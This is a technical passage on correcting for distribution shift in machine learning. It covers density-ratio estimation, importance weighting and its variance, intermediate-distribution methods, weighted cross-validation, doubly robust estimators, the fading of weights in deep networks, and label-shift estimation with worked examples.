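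The simplest experiment by Rhodes and colleagues has a single feature, with mean 0 in both samples. Its standard deviation is 1 in the broad sample, which represents the training data here, and one millionth in the narrow sample, which represents deployment. The log ratio is b − wx². They set b to its true value, so the classifier had only w to learn, and they searched a grid of values for w to rule out a failure of the optimiser. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the estimate of w was still far from the true value.

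The cause is the gap between the samples. Almost all narrow inputs lie within a few millionths of 0, while the nearest of 10,000 broad inputs is typically about 0.0001 away, or 100 narrow standard deviations. Any w that makes the ratio fall from high to low somewhere in that gap separates the samples almost perfectly. A smaller w also raises the fitted ratio at the narrow inputs, which lowers the loss slightly, and no broad input is close enough to counteract this. The classifier can therefore be highly accurate even when the ratio it gives is far from the true one.

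The sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly, and Rhodes and colleagues saw the same pattern with other common losses. The KL divergence in this experiment is only about 13 nats, so 20 nats is not a safe limit.

Micaletto (2026), in *Overlap, Not Moments*, studies a classifier for which the density ratio is known up to one constant, a problem that arises when statisticians compare models. The number of inputs needed to estimate the constant is inversely proportional to the average of c(x)(1 − c(x)) over the pooled data, where c(x) is the true probability that input x came from the first of the two samples. This average lies between half the best classifier's error rate and the full error rate, so the difficulty of estimating the constant depends roughly on how many pooled inputs the best classifier assigns to the wrong sample. If the samples do not overlap at all,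 the estimated constant is 0 or infinity.

With 10,000 inputs in each sample and m = 3, the best classifier misclassifies about 1,300. These errors are more than enough for learning the constant, but using the ratio as weights leaves an effective sample size of about 1. Micaletto cites an older calculation by Meng and Wong for the same Gaussian shift, in which the relative variance of the estimated constant grows like m·exp(m²/8) with a classifier and like exp(m²) with weighting. At m = 3, these expressions equal about 9 and 8,103. A real domain classifier needs more data because it has to learn the whole shape of the ratio. With few inputs and many features, it can fail at much smaller shifts, as may have happened with Afrin and Shihab's 40 texts.

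### Estimating the ratio through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy, telescoping density-ratio estimation, inserts a chain of intermediate distributions between training and deployment. With p_0 = p and p_K = q,

q(x)/p(x) = [p_1(x)/p_0(x)] · [p_2(x)/p_1(x)] · … · [p_K(x)/p_(K−1)(x)].

The method has three steps.

1. Pair each training input x_0 with a random deployment input x_K and mix them. For continuous data the mixture is √(1 − a²)·x_0 + a·x_K, with a rising from 0 to 1 along the chain. For discrete data, replace some features of x_0 with those of x_K, and replace more at each step.
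2. Train a classifier to tell each intermediate sample from the next. The classifiers share most of one neural network.
3. Multiply the estimated ratios.

In the Gaussian example with m = 10, the KL divergence is 50. If a takes the values 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the intermediate distributions are N(1, 1), N(2, 1), ..., N(10, 1), and each neighbouring pair has a divergence of only 0.5. The k-th log ratio is x − k + ½, and the ten log ratios add up to 10x − 50, which is the correct log r(x).

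In the experiment with the narrow and broad samples, telescoping with 100 inputs was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. In another, with 320 correlated features, a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while telescoping was accurate up to about 80. Rhodes and colleagues leave open why telescoping needs so much less data. They also point out that telescoping evaluates every ratio in the chain at the same x, but fits each classifier only to inputs from its own part of the chain. For m = 10, the team fits the last classifier to inputs near 9 and 10, then applies it to training inputs near 0. This did no harm in Rhodes and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the classifiers share parameters.

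Later methods focus on the path between the two distributions. *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds* replaces simple mixtures with a family of curves from information geometry. It weights the original data using the current ratio estimate to obtain intermediate samples, re-estimates the ratio, and repeats. Poor overlap can therefore make the intermediate samples unreliable too. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 lowered the average error only from 35.4 to 34.1, a difference smaller than the variation between trials.

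With infinitely many steps, the sum of log ratios becomes an integral, log r(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt, and a neural network can learn the integrand. In theory every smooth path gives the same answer, but in practice the estimates depend heavily on the path. In *A Minimum Variance Path Principle*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this dependence to a term that the usual training loss omits, the variance of ∂/∂t log p_t(x) along the path. They adapt the path to the data by minimising this variance, an approach they describe as a heuristic.

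On a problem with 160 features and a true divergence of 40 nats, their learned path gave an average estimate of 40.6, while five fixed paths gave between 31.5 and 41.7. At 10 nats all the fixed paths were within 0.6 of the truth, so the choice of path matters mainly for large gaps. The learned path's estimate also depends on how the user constrains the mixture. It was 37.2 under their other constraint, about the same as the 37.1 from a simple linear path. These estimates are averages of log r, so small errors in them correspond to large errors in the weights. An estimate 2.9 nats too low makes the typical ratio too small by a factor of about 18.

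None of these methods reduces the variance of the true ratio. In the Gaussian example, a divergence of 20 nats corresponds to m = 6.3, where the effective fraction is exp(−40), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A well-chosen model can still learn the weights at divergences far too large for them to be useful. Path-based methods are valuable for measuring how far apart two distributions are, but they help with reweighting mainly when the true ratio has moderate variance and a single classifier still fails to estimate it.

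### Deployment inputs outside the training support

In the earlier example, 10% of deployment scenes contain snow but no training scene does. If the other scenes have the same distribution in both sets, r is 0.9 at every training example, so all the weights are equal. The effective sample size is therefore n, its maximum, even though the weighted average includes no scenes with snow.

An average weight of 0.9 instead of 1 could mean that 10% of deployment inputs are unlike anything in the training data, but it could also come from ordinary estimation error. A more direct check is to take the deployment inputs that the domain classifier gives a probability close to 1 of coming from deployment, and search the training data for similar ones.

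No sample can prove that the support condition fails. If one training scene in 100,000 contained snow, a set of 10,000 scenes would still have a 90% chance of containing none. Such a set has no snow scenes to reweight, whether snow is rare or impossible in the training distribution, but collecting more data from the same source would eventually help if snow is only rare.

When the loss has known limits, the team can bound the average loss in deployment. Suppose 10% of deployment scenes have snow, the model's average loss on the other scenes is 0.12, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. The average loss in deployment then lies between 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108 and 0.108 + 0.1 = 0.208. Narrowing that range requires either labels for snowy scenes or an assumption about how the model behaves in snow, which the team cannot check with the data it has.

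### Capping, flattening and relative ratios

Several remedies lower the variance but add some bias. The next table compares them in the Gaussian example at m = 2. The last two columns show the average of x and of the loss x² under the weighted training distribution. These averages assume unlimited data and weights that have been divided by their average. The correct values in deployment are 2 and 5.

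| Weights | Effective fraction | Average of x | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 1.8% | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Ratio capped at 100 | 5.0% | 1.90 | 4.44 |
| Ratio capped at 10 | 15% | 1.56 | 3.02 |
| Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | 21% | 1.43 | 2.69 |
| Square root of the ratio | 37% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| No weights | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Capping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. A cap of 10 affects inputs above x = 2.15. The total weight falls from 1 to 0.72, so the weighted data leave out 28% of the deployment mass, all from the region where deployment inputs are most unlike training inputs.

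The best cap depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 training examples and the true ratios as weights, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 1.1 for the weighted estimate of the average loss. A cap of 10 almost eliminates this error but makes the estimate 2.0 too low, so it adds more error than it removes. A cap of 100 gives a bias of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.25, which is better than using a cap of 10 or the true ratios. With a million examples, the true ratios would be best, because their standard error would be 0.11 while the bias from the cap would stay the same.

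Flattening raises every weight to a power γ between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example, the weighted training inputs then follow N(γm, 1), and the effective fraction is exp(−γ²m²). Taking square roots (γ = ½) at m = 2 therefore gives N(1, 1), halfway between the training and deployment distributions. Estimates made with these weights are accurate for that intermediate population rather than either real one. For training a model, flattened weights may still work better than no weights or full weights.

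The relative ratio, which Yamada and colleagues also used for testing, changes the denominator. For a number α between 0 and 1 it is

r_α(x) = q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)) = r(x) / (α r(x) + 1 − α).

The relative ratio cannot exceed 1/α, because its denominator is at least α q(x). With α = 0.1 the limit is 10, the same as for the lower cap in the table, but the relative ratio also shrinks weights below the limit, so it gives a larger effective fraction and more bias than capping does.

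A domain classifier already estimates a relative ratio. If α is the share of deployment inputs in the pooled data, Bayes' rule gives r_α(x) = c(x)/α, where c(x) is the classifier's probability. Using the probability rather than the odds as the weight keeps the weights bounded without a separate cap. It also avoids dividing by 1 − c(x), which magnifies small errors in c(x) when c(x) is near 1.

### Estimating an unbounded ratio

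An unbounded density ratio isn't necessarily a serious problem for weighting. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* gives the example of training inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs with density −log(x). The ratio goes to infinity as x approaches 0, but E_p[r²] is 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual sample size. Estimating such a ratio is harder to justify, because every function a Gaussian kernel method can fit is bounded.

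The 2026 paper deals with this by using a kernel method to estimate the relative ratio r_α, which is bounded. It then truncates the estimate so that the ordinary ratio r cannot exceed a cap D, and recovers r from r = (1 − α) r_α / (1 − α r_α).

The guarantees rest on several assumptions. The inputs must lie in a compact set, which for numeric features means a closed and bounded range, so the theorems do not strictly cover the Gaussian example. The relative ratio must be smooth enough for the kernel method to represent it, with a smoothness index s of at least ½. The ratio must also have a finite moment E_p[r^k] for some k above 2. With n inputs from each distribution, the root mean squared error of the estimated ratio then shrinks at the rate

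n^(−(s/(2s + 1)) · (1 − 4/k)).

The exponent is negative only if k exceeds 4. A ratio whose moments are finite only up to order 3 satisfies the stated assumption, but its error bound does not shrink as n grows. If all moments are finite, the rate approaches n^(−s/(2s + 1)), which is close to n^(−1/4) for the least smooth ratios allowed.

Under the theorem, the cap should grow as n^(2s/(k(2s + 1))). For s = 1 and k = 8, the cap is n^(1/12), or 2.2 for 10,000 inputs and 3.2 for a million. A cap that low would remove most of the correction in the Gaussian example at m = 2. The theorem shows that consistent estimation is possible, but it is a poor guide to choosing a cap for a real dataset.

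For regression with the estimated weights, the paper proves nearly the same rate as with a known ratio if all moments are finite and the number of unlabelled inputs grows at least as fast as n^(1 + 1/(2s)), where n is the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labelled examples would need a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution if s = 1, and 100 million if s = ½.

The paper contrasts its assumptions with those of other recent work. Feng and colleagues (2024) fit a truncated ratio with neural networks and let the truncation limit rise with the sample size, but their smoothness assumption changes as the limit rises. Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimate the logarithm of the ratio and assume the ratio stays above a positive constant, which again excludes the Gaussian example.

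### Changing the question or the data

Using fewer features can raise the effective sample size without adding bias. The density ratio of a summary is the average of r over the inputs that share that summary, and averaging cannot increase the variance. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 features that shifted by 0.1 affect the label. The squared shifts of those 100 add up to 1, so a ratio based on them alone gives an effective sample size of 37% of the actual sample, instead of 1/22,000 of it. As with any summary of the input, dropping features is safe only if the label doesn't depend on them once the remaining features are known.

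The team could also restrict the target population to the deployment inputs that the training data cover. At m = 2, it could limit its claims to inputs with a ratio below 10, which make up 56% of the deployment inputs. The effective sample size is then 18% of the training sample, slightly more than with a cap of 10, and the weighted average is correct for the restricted population. The team gives up any claim about the other 44%, which it could send to a human expert or a more cautious model. It should set the limit before it sees the losses, or it could choose the population on which the model looks best.

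A team that can label deployment inputs doesn't need weights, and can use the effective sample size to judge how many labels to collect. At m = 2, 10,000 weighted training examples have an effective sample size of 183, so labels for about 183 randomly chosen deployment inputs should estimate the average loss equally well. At m = 1, the team would need 3,679 labels, and weighting may cost less.

The comparison assumes that the losses are unrelated to the weights, but this is often false because models tend to do worst on unfamiliar inputs. For the model that always predicts 0, the loss x² is large where the weights are large. At m = 2 with 10,000 training examples, the large-sample variance of its weighted average loss is 1.15. The loss on a single random deployment input has variance 18, so averaging the loss over 16 labelled deployment inputs would give about the same precision.

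The team can also combine the two sources. It estimates the average loss from weighted training data where the ratio is below 10, and from a newly labeled random sample of deployment inputs where the ratio is higher. It then adds the two averages in proportions 0.56 and 0.44. This uses all the new labels in the region that the training data cover worst.

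## Training on the reweighted data

If the overlap is good enough for the weights to be usable, the team can use them in four steps to train the model it will deploy.

1. Attach an importance weight w_i to each training example, using cross-fitted ratios. Cap or flatten the weights if a few examples hold most of the total.
2. For each candidate setting, such as the type of model or the strength λ of the regularisation, find the parameters θ that minimise (1/n) Σ_i w_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i) + λ‖θ‖².
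3. Score every fitted model by its weighted loss on held-out training examples.
4. Tune an unweighted model as well, score it with the same weights, and keep it unless the weighted model is clearly better.

The last step is there because weighting usually increases the variance of the fit, while the bias it removes may be small or zero.

### Weighting the loss or resampling the data

Most software accepts the weights as an extra argument when it fits a model. The team should first divide them by their average, because their scale can affect training. If the model is regularised, doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the regularisation strength λ, so weights on the wrong scale change how flexible the model is. Without regularisation, the scale does not affect the solution, but in gradient descent doubling the weights still doubles the step taken to reduce the loss.

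Neural networks usually learn from small batches, but the average used to rescale the weights should come from the whole training set, not from each batch. In the weather example, the weights should raise rainy scenes from 5% to 20% of the total. With batches of 16 scenes, 44% of the batches contain no rain. If the team rescales the weights within each batch, the dry scenes in those batches each get a weight of 1, and rain makes up only 17% of the total on average.

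Alternatively, the team can draw training examples with probability proportional to their weights and train on the resampled data as usual. The expected loss is the same. Resampling avoids the occasional very large gradient from a heavily weighted example, but it adds randomness without adding information. An example with a weight of 100 appears about 100 times in the new dataset, so the team must split off the validation data before resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same example will end up in both the training and validation sets.

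The team could also discard examples. From 10,000 training scenes, it could keep all 500 rainy ones and a random 2,000 of the 9,500 dry ones, which gives 20% rain without repeating scenes. This leaves 2,500 scenes, whereas weighting all 10,000 gives an effective sample size of about 6,800.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

An example that can be solved exactly shows how much weighting can help. The true relation is y = x², without noise, and the model is a straight line, y = a + bx. The training inputs follow N(0, 1), and the deployment inputs follow N(1, 1).

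Under N(0, 1), x² has mean 1 and is uncorrelated with x, so the unweighted least-squares fit is the flat line y = 1. Its squared error in deployment is E_q[(x² − 1)²] = 10 − 4 + 1 = 7.

With the true ratio as the weight, the fit minimises the mean squared error under N(1, 1). If x = 1 + z, where z follows N(0, 1), then x² = 1 + 2z + z². The best linear fit in z is 2 + 2z, which is the line y = 2x. The residual is z² − 1, so the mean squared error is 2.

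| Weights | Fitted line | Error in training | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | y = 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Square root of the ratio | y = x + 0.75 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| True ratio | y = 2x | 7 | 2 |

Each line fits best where its weights are concentrated, and the weighted line fits the original training population much worse. Flattened weights give almost 80% of the improvement and keep an effective sample size of 78% of the data, compared with 37% for the true ratio.

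These figures assume unlimited data. With n training examples and the true ratio, the expected deployment error is about 2 + 177/n when n is large, or 2.18 for 1,000 examples. A line fitted to n labelled deployment examples would have an error of about 2 + 12/n, so matching it takes about 15 times as many training examples. This factor is larger than the 2.7 implied by the effective sample size because the line's errors are largest where the weights are largest.

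### When the model can represent the truth

Now suppose the model is a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², and the labels have added noise with variance σ². The model can represent the true curve, so the true curve minimises the expected error under any distribution of inputs. The weighted and unweighted fits therefore both converge to it, and weighting has no bias to remove.

The two fits differ in variance, however. For large n, the expected deployment error above the noise is 6.5σ²/n for the unweighted fit and 17.7σ²/n for the weighted fit. The second is larger by a factor of e, which equals 1 + χ², the factor by which weighting reduces the effective sample size. For a shift of m = 2, this factor is 55.

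A model is misspecified if none of its parameter settings gives the true relation. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023), Shimodaira's 2000 paper established that, for models with a fixed number of parameters, whether weighting helps depends on whether the model is misspecified. If it is, weighted maximum likelihood finds the version closest to the truth on the deployment inputs, while unweighted maximum likelihood finds the one closest on the training inputs. If the model is correct, unweighted maximum likelihood is already the best choice.

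Several later papers found that flexible methods, such as nearest neighbours and kernel regression, also do well under covariate shift without weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that most of these papers assume the model can represent the true function, so their results agree with Shimodaira's. They then study the case where a flexible model cannot represent it.

Their method, kernel ridge regression, fits a function from a space determined by the kernel and penalises functions that vary sharply. The projection is the function in that space that is closest to the true function on average over a given distribution of inputs. They prove that the fit converges to the projection for the distribution the weights produce, which is the training distribution with uniform weights and the deployment distribution with the true ratio. Their error bound therefore has one part that shrinks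 as the data grow and another, the distance between the two projections, that does not. The second part is zero if the space contains the true function or can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

Another simulation used training inputs from N(0, 0.5), deployment inputs from N(1.5, 0.3) and a Gaussian kernel. When the true curve was smooth, the unweighted model was slightly more accurate at its best level of regularisation. When the curve was almost a step, jumping from 0 to 1 near x = 1, the weighted model was more accurate. When the model was a straight line instead of a Gaussian kernel model, weighting clearly helped even for the smooth curve.

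Gaussian kernels can approximate a curve like the step as closely as desired with enough data, so the result for the step does not come from two different projections. With limited data, regularisation keeps the fitted function smoother than the true one, so the model must make errors, and the weights influence where. A team should therefore judge misspecification by what the regularised model can fit with the data available, not by what it could fit in theory.

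### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation estimates the error on the training population, so it can choose the wrong model for deployment. In the straight-line example, it estimates an error of 2 for y = 1 and 7 for y = 2x, so it selects y = 1, which is worse in deployment.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proposed importance-weighted cross-validation in 2007. It differs from ordinary cross-validation only in the score, which is the average of w_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) over the held-out training examples. Under covariate shift, this average estimates the deployment loss. It gives the two lines errors of 7 and 2, which ranks them correctly.

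Every candidate must be scored with the same validation weights, even if some were trained with flattened weights or none. Otherwise the scores measure error on different populations. A candidate trained and scored with uniform weights would appear to have an error of 2, which is its error on the training population.

The drawback is that the weighted estimate is noisy. For the lines y = 1 and y = 2x, the true difference in deployment error is 5. With 1,000 held-out training examples weighted by the true ratio, the large-sample standard error of the estimated difference is about 2.6. Labels for about 45 random deployment inputs would give the same precision. If the team can obtain a few dozen such labels, it should use them to choose between the final candidates.

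*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of adaptation methods, measured how well this score predicts accuracy in deployment. The correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.71 for circular validation, which adapts a model to the deployment data, uses it to label those data, adapts back to the training data, and checks the resulting predictions against the original labels. Three other scores that need no deployment labels had correlations of 0.06 or less. Even for the two best scores, a value near 1 could correspond to a true accuracy anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

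### What the generalisation bounds imply

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's loss on new data can exceed its loss on the examples used to fit it. Cortes and colleagues proved one in 2010 for training with any weights v(x), which need not equal the true ratio. For a loss between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it has the form

deployment loss ≤ weighted training loss + E_p|r(x) − v(x)| + C_n √E_p[v(x)²].

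The second term on the right is the error from using the wrong weights, and the third is the error from variation in the weights. The third term's factor C_n increases with the flexibility of the model and falls as the number of examples grows. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe a good choice of weights as one that balances these two errors.

The Gaussian example with m = 2 shows the trade-off. With the true ratio, the second term is 0 and the square root in the third is 7.4. Capping the ratio at 10 raises the second term to 0.28 and reduces the square root to 1.8, which lowers the bound if C_n is above about 0.05. With no weights, the square root is 1 but the second term is 1.37, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

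The bound has to hold for every relation between input and label, so it includes a penalty for incorrect weights even when they do no harm. The quadratic model converges to the true relation without weights, yet its bound contains the same 1.37. Gogolashvili and colleagues replace this penalty with the distance between the two projections, which is 0 for the quadratic model. However, computing that distance requires knowing the true relation.

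Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a bound on the error rate of neural-network classifiers. The bound depends on each example's margin, which measures how far the network's output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary after dividing out the size of the parameters. For any threshold γ, the bound is the ratio-weighted share of training examples with margins below γ, plus a term proportional to √(1 + χ²)/(γ√n) and smaller terms. The training weights affect the bound only by changing the margins.

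The factor 1 + χ² also reduces the effective sample size. It depends on the two populations, and no choice of training weights can lower it.

### Doubly robust methods

Weighting fails if the estimated ratio is wrong. Doubly robust methods, which statisticians developed for missing data and causal inference, add a second model to reduce the effect of errors in the ratio.

Let g(x) be the expected loss at input x, and let ĝ(x) be an estimate from a regression of the observed losses on the inputs. The team estimates the average deployment loss as

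(1/n_q) Σ_j ĝ(x′_j) + (1/n_p) Σ_i w_i (ℓ_i − ĝ(x_i)).

The first sum averages the predicted loss over the deployment inputs. The second uses the weighted training examples to correct the prediction. With unlimited data, and with w and ĝ held fixed, the error of the estimate is

E_p[(w(x) − r(x)) (g(x) − ĝ(x))].

The error is 0 if either the weights or the predicted losses are correct. If both are slightly wrong, the error is a product of two small quantities.

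The earlier model that always predicts 0 has loss x², and its deployment loss is 2 at m = 1. The straight-line weights 1 + x from the least-squares fit give an estimate of 1. A regression that underestimates every loss by 20%, ĝ(x) = 0.8x², gives 1.6. The doubly robust estimate combines these weights with this regression and gives 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8.

The same idea works for training. Suppose the team must deploy a straight line because it needs a model that people can check by hand. It can fit a quadratic to the labelled data without weights, use it to predict labels for the deployment inputs, and fit the line to those predictions. In the example, this gives y = 2x. Adding the weighted residuals of the quadratic protects the line against errors in the quadratic. The team should cross-fit the quadratic, as it does the ratio.

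The two models can still fail together, because the ratio is hardest to estimate where training examples are scarce, and the regression has to extrapolate there. If the training data contains no snow, double robustness doesn't protect against errors on snowy deployment scenes.

### Why the effect fades in neural networks

Large neural networks can usually fit every training label, so they seem to belong with the quadratic rather than the straight line. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested how the weights affect such networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs in CIFAR-10. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1 and recorded the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

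Early in training, the share followed the weights, but after 1,000 passes through the data it no longer clearly depended on them. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, and when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

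An L2 penalty, the λ‖θ‖² term in the training objective, restored part of the effect of weighting the loss, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing images of one class changed the networks' predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Discarding data may therefore work in a network where weighting the loss does not.

Xu and colleagues explain the fading through the loss that classifiers minimise. For an example that the network classifies correctly, the usual loss is close to exp(−sγ_i), where γ_i is the example's margin and s grows with the size of the parameters. Multiplying it by a weight gives

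w_i exp(−sγ_i) = exp(−s(γ_i − log(w_i)/s)).

A weight of 256 has the same effect as moving the example closer to the decision boundary by log(256)/s, or about 5.5/s. Once the network separates the classes, gradient descent can always reduce the loss by enlarging the parameters, so s keeps growing and the effect of the weight shrinks towards 0. The examples with the smallest margins then determine the boundary, whatever their weights.

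For linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues prove that the boundary approaches the one with the largest possible margin at a rate of 1/log t after t steps, so halving the remaining distance can require squaring the number of steps. This fits the experiments, where the weights still had an effect long after the networks reached perfect training accuracy. Fine-tuning BERT usually takes three or four passes through the data, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

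If a linear classifier cannot separate the data, the weights permanently influence the solution. An L2 penalty also preserves their influence by stopping s from growing, which dropout does not do. Regression networks have a similar problem, because a network that fits every training label exactly has a weighted loss of 0 for any choice of weights.

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with three random starting points. The effect of weights from 1:128 to 128:1 disappeared after about 230 passes over the training data. An L2 penalty again restored part of the effect when the classes were equally common, but made no difference when one class was up to 16 times rarer than the other.

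Both studies weighted examples by class, which corrects for changed label proportions but not for covariate shift. Vo also tried weights for covariate shift by merging cats and dogs into "animal" and cars and trucks into "vehicle", then changing the mix within each group. All three networks, including one trained without any shift, had a test accuracy of about 0.503. This is no better than chance, so the test cannot show whether the weights help. But the explanation by Xu and colleagues does not depend on where the weights come from, so the effect of weights based on the density ratio should fade as well.

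Stopping training early may preserve the benefit of weighting. When Byrd and Lipton weighted one of ten image classes more heavily and scored accuracy with the same weights, weighting helped early in training, but the benefit faded. They suggest that earlier successes with weighted networks may depend on when training stopped. One study they cite trained for 10 passes over the data, while some of their own networks needed up to 200 for test accuracy to converge.

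Stopping early can also leave the network undertrained. Xu and colleagues warn that early stopping and strong regularisation preserve the effect of the weights but also change the margins, so they may not improve accuracy on new data. The team should choose the stopping time and λ by importance-weighted cross-validation. It could also train a regularised linear model on a pretrained network's embeddings, using the importance weights. Such a model is less likely to separate the training data, so the weights keep their influence.

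### The SKADA-Bench comparison

Lalou and colleagues compared 20 methods that adapt a model without training a deep network. Seven of them reweight the training data. They tested the methods on four simulated datasets and eight real ones with images, text, tables and brain signals. The real datasets provide 51 pairs of training and deployment data, such as handwritten digits from two different collections. They chose each method's settings without deployment labels, then chose them again with the labels to measure how much performance drops when those labels are unavailable.

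The table shows accuracy for the six methods that weight examples by their inputs. The first three columns are for simulated covariate shift in two dimensions, where the classes have a curved boundary. The last two are averages over the eight real datasets, with each counted equally.

| Weights | Simulated: linear model | Simulated: kernel SVM | Simulated: boosted trees | Real data | Real data, tuned with deployment labels |
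|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Two fitted normal densities | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Two kernel density estimates | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| KLIEP | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Domain classifier | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
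| Trained on labelled deployment data | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The simulated results match the theory of misspecification. A linear model cannot follow the curved boundary. Without weights, it scores 11 points below a model trained on deployment data, and the best weights recover 9 of those points. The kernel SVM, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, loses only 4 points without weights, and boosted trees lose none. Lalou and colleagues give the same explanation, that a complex model can work well on both populations and so needs weights less.

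The results also depended on the estimator. KLIEP's weights had no effect on the linear model's accuracy, and the domain classifier's weights reduced it to 0.55. The benchmark varied only the type of domain classifier, so it does not show how well a recalibrated one would do. Weights from normal densities were the best in two dimensions but the worst on real data, where they lowered accuracy on the digits and the brain signals to about the level of random guessing.

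Lalou and colleagues explain the results on real data differently. They suspect that the training data do not cover the deployment inputs, particularly in the three image datasets. Tuning then often selects settings that make the weights nearly uniform, which would explain why accuracy stays close to the unweighted model's.

When they chose the settings using deployment labels, average accuracy rose by at most 2 points for the five methods other than normal densities. It should have risen much more if good weights were available and the tuning had merely missed them, so poor tuning is not the main cause. The flexibility of the models explains the result in the simulation, but it can't on the real datasets. A flexible model that needed no correction would be nearly as accurate as one trained on deployment data, but the gap on these datasets is 22 points.

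Linear optimal transport, which moves and rescales the training inputs to resemble the deployment inputs, reached an average accuracy of 0.71 on the same datasets. It raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.64 on the digits and from 0.59 to 0.82 on newsgroup posts. These gains support the explanation of Lalou and colleagues, because moving the inputs can help when the two samples do not overlap. But it can also help when the samples overlap and the relation between input and label has changed, as when one camera records every scene as darker, so accuracy alone does not show which case applies.

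## Detecting and correcting a change in label proportions

Weights based on r(x) correct for covariate shift, but not for label shift. Suppose a model flags chest X-rays that show signs of pneumonia. In the training data, 10% of patients have pneumonia. The model flags 80% of them (its true-positive rate) and 10% of the other patients (its false-positive rate), so it flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of all X-rays. In winter, 30% of patients have pneumonia, but sick and healthy lungs each look the same as before. The model now flags 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%.

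For simplicity, suppose the flag is the only input. The density ratio is then 0.31/0.17 = 1.82 for a flagged X-ray and 0.69/0.83 = 0.83 for an unflagged one. These weights correctly raise the share of flagged X-rays to 31%, but raise the share of pneumonia only to 16%. Among flagged patients, 47% had pneumonia in training and 77% have it in winter, but weights based only on the input leave this figure at 47%. A ratio based on the whole image would bring the share of pneumonia closer to 30%, but would reach 30% only if the image always determined the diagnosis.

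The correct weight is the ratio of the joint densities. Under label shift, p(x|y) cancels from it:

q(x, y)/p(x, y) = p(x|y) q(y) / (p(x|y) p(y)) = q(y)/p(y) = w(y).

In the example, w is 0.30/0.10 = 3 for patients with pneumonia and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for the others. The team has to estimate two numbers instead of a function of thousands of pixels. Liu and Guo (2026) show in *Learning under Target Shift* that r(x) is the average of w(y) over the labels of training examples with input x. For flagged X-rays, this average is 0.47 × 3 + 0.53 × 0.78 = 1.82.

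### Black Box Shift Estimation

Without deployment labels, the team cannot measure q(y) directly. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which infers q(y) from an ordinary classifier's predictions in five steps.

1. Split the labelled training data in half and train a classifier on the first half.
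2. On the second half, record the share of examples with each combination of prediction and true label.
3. Run the classifier on the deployment inputs and record the share that receives each prediction.
4. Solve a system of linear equations for the weights w(y).
5. Replace any negative weight with 0 and retrain, multiplying each example's loss by the weight of its label.

In the example, step 2 gives this table.

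| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Not flagged | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Multiplying each column by its weight must reproduce the shares of predictions in deployment:

0.08 w₁ + 0.09 w₀ = 0.31
0.02 w₁ + 0.81 w₀ = 0.69.

The solution is w₁ = 3 and w₀ = 0.78. The equations hold because label shift doesn't change the true-positive and false-positive rates. The prediction depends only on the image, and the images of each class have the same distribution as before.

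With two classes, the system reduces to a formula that González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call adjusted classify and count:

share of positives = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Here the correction gives (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

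BBSE works with biased or uncalibrated classifiers, but it makes three assumptions. Two of them are that the change is a label shift and that every class in deployment also occurs in training. Suppose 10% of winter patients have a new disease, the model flags half of those patients, and the other 90% have the same mix of classes as in training. The model then flags 20.3% of all X-rays, and the formula gives 15% as the share of pneumonia, although the true share has fallen to 9%.

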